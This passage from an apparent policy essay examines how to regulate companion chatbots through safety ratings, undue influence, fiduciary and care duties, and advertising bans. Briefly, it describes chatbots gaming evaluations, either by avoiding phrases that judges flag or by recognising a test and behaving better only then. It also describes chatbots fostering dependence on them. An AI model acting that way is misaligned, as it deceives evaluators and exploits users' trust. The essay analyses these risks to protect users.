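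He expects chatbot ratings to push companies towards safer designs, inform parents and other users, improve public debate and give regulators leads for enforcement. The EU's AI Office could run the scheme, as could an independent non-profit or a group of member states that simply started testing. He also wants the law to stop companies from obstructing testers, for example by changing their terms of service. This protection deserves support whether or not the ratings go ahead, because every outside test described here depends on access that a company could withdraw.

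ImpactBench already publishes ratings as "nutrition labels" for each model. But nobody has yet shown, for ImpactBench or any other chatbot test, that people who use a chatbot with a good score become less dependent than people who use one with a bad score. Until somebody does, a rating would describe how a chatbot behaves more than how safe it is.

The obvious objection is that companies would design chatbots to pass the test. Designing cars to pass crash tests is mostly a good thing, because a car that protects a dummy in a realistic crash tends to protect a driver. Kran and colleagues recommend training models against DarkBench. Some evidence suggests that such training can have wider benefits, since a model trained on feedback from *EIBench*'s simulated users also did better on other tests of emotional and social skill.

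With attachment, though, changes that raise a chatbot's score could make the problem worse. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a company that toned down a very effusive chatbot might gain a star while making its users more attached. The company could also train the chatbot to avoid the phrases that judges look for, replacing "I missed you" with a question about the user's day, and keep people chatting just as long.

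A company might even cheat on an audit. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A chatbot that recognised a test could likewise behave better than usual, even if nobody had programmed it to.

Testers can make this harder by keeping some scenarios secret, changing them every year and using ordinary accounts in the app. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the scores, which is why ImpactBench publishes its transcripts. A rating body could publish each year's scenarios after it stops using them. It should also follow some users of highly rated and poorly rated chatbots for several months, which is the only way to find out whether the star ratings reflect how the chatbots affect people.

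The example user would see a rating before she subscribed, when she could still choose another app without losing a confidant. But she was looking for a friend, so she might take five stars for emotional boundaries as a sign that the app was cold.

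## Duties that arise from the relationship itself

A safety rating might help the example user choose an app, but it would do little for her in week eight, when she trusts the chatbot and the company wants another year's fee. Judges have long handled cases in which someone wins another person's trust and then profits from it. They look at the whole relationship and don't need to find a false statement or a forbidden message. Several scholars want to apply similar reasoning to companies that run chatbots.

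### Undue influence

English courts can undo a gift or contract that one person obtained through undue influence over another. The leading modern case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. It combined eight appeals about wives who had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts.

Lord Nicholls explained that undue influence takes two forms. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. In the other, a person gains influence through a relationship and takes unfair advantage of it, sometimes "without any specific overt acts of persuasion". The second form fits influence built through a relationship well, because nobody has to identify the message that caused the harm.

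The person who complains must normally prove her case, but two facts can shift the burden of producing evidence to the other side:

1. She placed trust and confidence in the other party, or the other party had gained power over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because ordinary motives such as friendship or charity do not readily account for it.

If she proves both facts, the court will infer undue influence unless the other party offers a satisfactory explanation. In some relationships, including doctor and patient, the law assumes that the influence existed, so she only has to prove the second fact.

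This shift would help a chatbot user because the company would have to explain from its own records how she came to spend the money.

US law is similar, though details vary by state. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies her in assuming that he will not act against her welfare. A person persuaded in this way can cancel the contract.

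### Why the doctrine ends in a transaction

*The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) mentions a man who spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. A court might well think such spending calls for an explanation. It would also have to decide a new question, whether trusting a character counts as trusting the company that runs it.

The example user's renewal is a much weaker case. She paid a known price for an app she enjoyed. Lord Nicholls said the law would be "open to ridicule" if it presumed undue influence whenever a patient agreed to pay a doctor's reasonable fees, and her renewal looks similar. When she left her club, she made no gift to the company and signed no contract with it, so a court would have nothing to undo.

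In a claim of undue influence, the court asks whether the influence existed when the claimant made the contract, so nobody has to establish when the relationship began. But the claimant can lose the claim by waiting too long to sue. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given almost all her property to a religious sisterhood she had joined. The Court of Appeal rejected her claim because she waited about six years after leaving before she sued. Someone who gradually recovers from an attachment to a chatbot could lose her claim in the same way.

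A claim can also succeed when the person was well informed. Lord Nicholls accepted that a person may fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. This is another reason to doubt that telling users they are talking to AI is enough.

A newer case shows how a court can protect people without measuring their attachment. In *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (UK Supreme Court, 2025), a woman was emotionally vulnerable when she met her partner, who later persuaded her to take out a £384,000 mortgage with him. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan would pay off his debts. The court held that this alone should have alerted the bank to possible undue influence, because she took on his debts and got nothing in return. The bank should therefore have taken steps to make sure she understood the risk.

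Lawmakers could copy this bright-line approach by requiring companion apps to pause and check before accepting unusually large payments. Such a rule might have protected the man who spent $10,000, but an ordinary yearly fee would not trigger it.

### Duties of loyalty

A fiduciary duty, or duty of loyalty, applies before anything has gone wrong. It requires someone in a position of trust, such as a doctor or lawyer, to put the other person's interests first. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that chatbots should meet this standard and that the duty could fall on the companies behind them.

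The legal scholar Jack Balkin had already proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". Erickson instead bases the duty on the chatbot's design. A company that makes a chatbot seem human, attentive and qualified to give advice should take on an adviser's responsibilities. It could not pursue engagement at the expense of users' mental wellbeing. It would have to disclose conflicts of interest, or refuse to advise if it had a serious one, and it could not harm users through its use of what they confided.

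This duty fits the example user better than undue influence does. The company gains if she relies more on the chatbot and less on her friends, so it has a conflict of interest whenever the chatbot comments on her friend. A loyal adviser might have asked what the friend was going through. English law can make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profits even if the client lost nothing, so she might recover her fee without proving why she left her club. She would still have to connect the fee to the disloyalty, since doctors are also allowed to charge for their work.

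Critics may call such a duty unworkable. Erickson replies that law firms and medical practices could have said the same about their own duties. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because doctors share a fairly clear idea of good treatment and nobody has a comparable standard for an artificial friend. It is hard to say, for example, whether a loyal chatbot would encourage a contented user to go out more.

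In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with users'. Erickson would put users' interests above engagement. A statute could require that, but some companies would then have to give up the designs that earn them the most.

Balkin hoped his idea would also survive free-speech challenges in the US, because states there already regulate what doctors and lawyers tell their clients. That argument weakened in 2018, when the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection.

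Frei and Sparzynski support a proposal by Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall University, that would require companies to detect emergencies and prevent harmful dependence. They cite similar duties in a North Carolina bill, SB 624, but North Carolina was not among the twelve states that had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026.

### Relational accountability

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, compare Australia's online safety code, the 2025 New York and California laws, and OpenAI's own policies. They call age checks "locks" and content filters "blocks", and think regulators need both. But both would do little for the example user, because locks don't protect adults who become vulnerable through illness, isolation or the relationship itself, and blocks miss dependence that develops through a pattern of interaction.

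They would add rules about the relationship and ways to hold companies to account. They consider OpenAI the most advanced on relationships. Under its policies, ChatGPT should respond to signs of emotional reliance and respect users' real-world relationships, and its systems move severely distressed users to a less emotive model. But nobody outside the company can enforce these policies or easily check them. Australia has the strongest accountability, with annual reports, complaint procedures and fines of up to A$49.9 million, but its code contains little about relationships.

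Fraser and colleagues want regulators to combine these approaches and add a broader, open-ended duty of care. Companies would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. The main justification is the company's power, since it controls the chatbot and profits from people's reliance on it, while users and their families bear most of the harm.

Companies would complain that they could not tell what such a duty required. Fraser and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure led the UK to turn a planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. They want regulators to publish guidance without making compliance with it a complete defence, and they suggest limiting the duty through established legal ideas such as reasonableness.

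Courts routinely apply reasonableness in negligence cases, so broad wording need not make a duty unworkable. But those cases usually start from an injury that the law already recognises. With chatbots, someone would first have to decide whether losing a club counts as an injury. Fraser and colleagues leave a detailed plan to future work.

For the example user, the duty would work much like California's reasonable-measures standard, except that it would also protect adults. A regulator could call the company careless for never testing whether its chatbot sided against users' friends, and would not need to know why the user left her club.

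### Advertising inside intimate conversations

Figueroa's proposal is narrower and would ban undisclosed promotion in intimate conversations. A user who asks a companion for comfort expects the answer to be for her benefit. A disguised advertisement exploits that expectation, even if all its claims about the product are true. The cost can also build up gradually. Someone who buys a $2 virtual gift three times a week spends $312 a year.

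One of his examples comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who had set Replika to act as a friend. Within three minutes of downloading the app, she got a message saying it missed her and offering a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture and invited her to subscribe to see it clearly.

Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. OpenAI announced plans for it in January 2026, and by the end of August its annualised advertising revenue had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October the advertisements were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

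These advertisements would probably be legal under Figueroa's ban. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says it labels them and they do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Figueroa says companion apps have not yet fully adopted conversational advertising, so his ban would mostly stop the practice before companies come to depend on it.

Labeling an ad does not stop the advertiser from benefiting from a personal conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's advertising system infers what users want from several turns of a conversation. OpenAI has safeguards meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. Its *Ad policies* list loneliness, grief and unhealthy emotional dependence among the sensitive contexts, and describe dependence as including "exclusive attachment or displacement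 of human support".

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reasonably questions whether a language model can tell which of billions of personal conversations are sensitive. But if OpenAI can recognise dependence well enough to withhold an advertisement, it would struggle to argue that it cannot recognise it for other purposes.

The example user pays for a subscription, and her chatbot never advertised anything. Figueroa's ban might have covered her renewal if the chatbot had urged her to renew while posing as a concerned friend. It would not cover what the chatbot said about her friend, because the chatbot was not selling anything with those remarks.

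### A duty of care based on how people use a chatbot

Goutbeek would restrict even labelled advertisements. If people use an AI product for emotional or therapeutic purposes, its provider would have to either carry no advertising or show that the product neither simulates empathy nor responds to therapeutic concerns. If that proves politically impossible, he would at least ban paid influence inside chatbots' answers. No major provider was selling such influence when he wrote in April 2026.

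He argues that subscriptions give companies better incentives, because every message costs them money and the ideal customer gets a lot of value from little use. That seems too optimistic for companion apps. The example user's company has no advertisers, but it still benefits if she feels unable to leave when her subscription runs out.

Goutbeek also proposes a duty of care for emotionally sensitive uses. It would depend on how people use a chatbot, regardless of how the company markets it, so it could cover ChatGPT when someone gradually turns it into a confidant. Companies would have to involve clinicians in design, monitor what happens to users and refer them to professionals where appropriate. They could not let a chatbot use guilt to keep users talking or claim to be in love with them. A company that did not want these duties would have to actively discourage people from using its product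 for their health.

His most useful idea for the example user may be data portability, which would let her take her data to another service. If another app could continue from where this one stopped, the company would have less power over her, though she might become dependent on its competitor instead. EU data-protection law already lets people take the data they provided, but it is less clear whether that right covers the chatbot's character or what it has inferred about them.

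If advertising pays for free chatbots, restricting it could leave poorer users without one. Goutbeek answers that tools with real medical benefits should go through medical approval, and that people lose little if the others disappear. This overlooks ordinary comfort, which people can miss even though it isn't medical treatment, as they miss a friend's company.

### When the relationship begins, and who decides

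Someone might ask ChatGPT for recipes in January and tell it about her divorce in March, and neither message would mark the start of a relationship. A duty that depends on emotional use needs a threshold, and the company would have to analyse private conversations to know when a user had crossed it.

Suppose a company's software checks a million users, 1% of whom are emotionally dependent. If it finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else, it would flag 9,000 dependent users and 19,800 others, so about two thirds of flagged users would not be dependent. If flagged users only stop seeing advertisements, the mistakes do little harm. If the chatbot becomes colder or keeps suggesting therapy, almost 20,000 people lose something they like for no good reason.

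A sensible law would therefore introduce protections at different stages of the relationship. Some, such as a ban on hidden advertising, could apply to everyone from the first conversation, while more intrusive measures would require clear signs of dependence.

This would also partly answer the charge of paternalism. An adult may choose to spend her evenings with a chatbot, just as she may choose to watch television. A rule that stops a company from exploiting her trust respects that choice more than a rule that tries to correct it. Erickson says a loyal chatbot should be an adviser and not a moral authority, so it could warn someone about vaping and still answer her questions. The example user's chatbot could ask whether she misses her club, and drop the subject if she says no.

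Companies might respond to a vague duty by making their chatbots cold or withdrawing them. When OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's simulated emotion and attachment, some users reported a sense of loss. Fraser and colleagues call this a secondary harm and want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, which a duty of care could require.

### What regulators could do without a new law

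| Proposal | The example user's renewal | Leaving her club | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undue influence | Probably too ordinary to need explaining | No transaction to undo | Courts, case by case |
| Duty of loyalty | Covered if the company exploited her trust to get it | Covered if the company put its interests first | Mainly legislators |
| Open-ended duty of care | Covered if the company was careless about foreseeable harm | The same, if losing company counts as harm | Legislators |
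| Ban on hidden promotion | Covered only if the chatbot promoted it in disguise | Not covered | Consumer regulators, to a large extent |
| Duty of care for emotional uses | Covered if the company used banned tactics | Might be covered by the duty to monitor users | Legislators |

Hidden promotion is the easiest to tackle under existing law. Figueroa points out that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats concealing a commercial purpose as misleading if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision. National authorities could apply that to a chatbot that presents a sponsored recommendation as friendly advice. They could also use the Directive's standard of professional diligence to require some of the care that Goutbeek wants, but only where consumers' economic decisions are involved.

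A general duty to act in users' best interests would almost certainly need legislation. Courts can recognise new relationships of trust but do so cautiously. Lord Nicholls noted that even a bank and its customer do not normally have the kind of relationship that undue influence requires. Banning clearly labelled advertisements from emotional conversations would also need a new law in most cases, because a label usually removes the deception.

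In the United States, the FTC could treat disguised advertising as deceptive in individual cases. Figueroa suggests that it also use its power to make rules about unfair or deceptive practices, which needs no new statute. But the FTC can propose such a rule only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent. It may therefore have to wait until disguised advertising is common in companion apps, when companies would already be making money from it and have a reason to oppose the rule.
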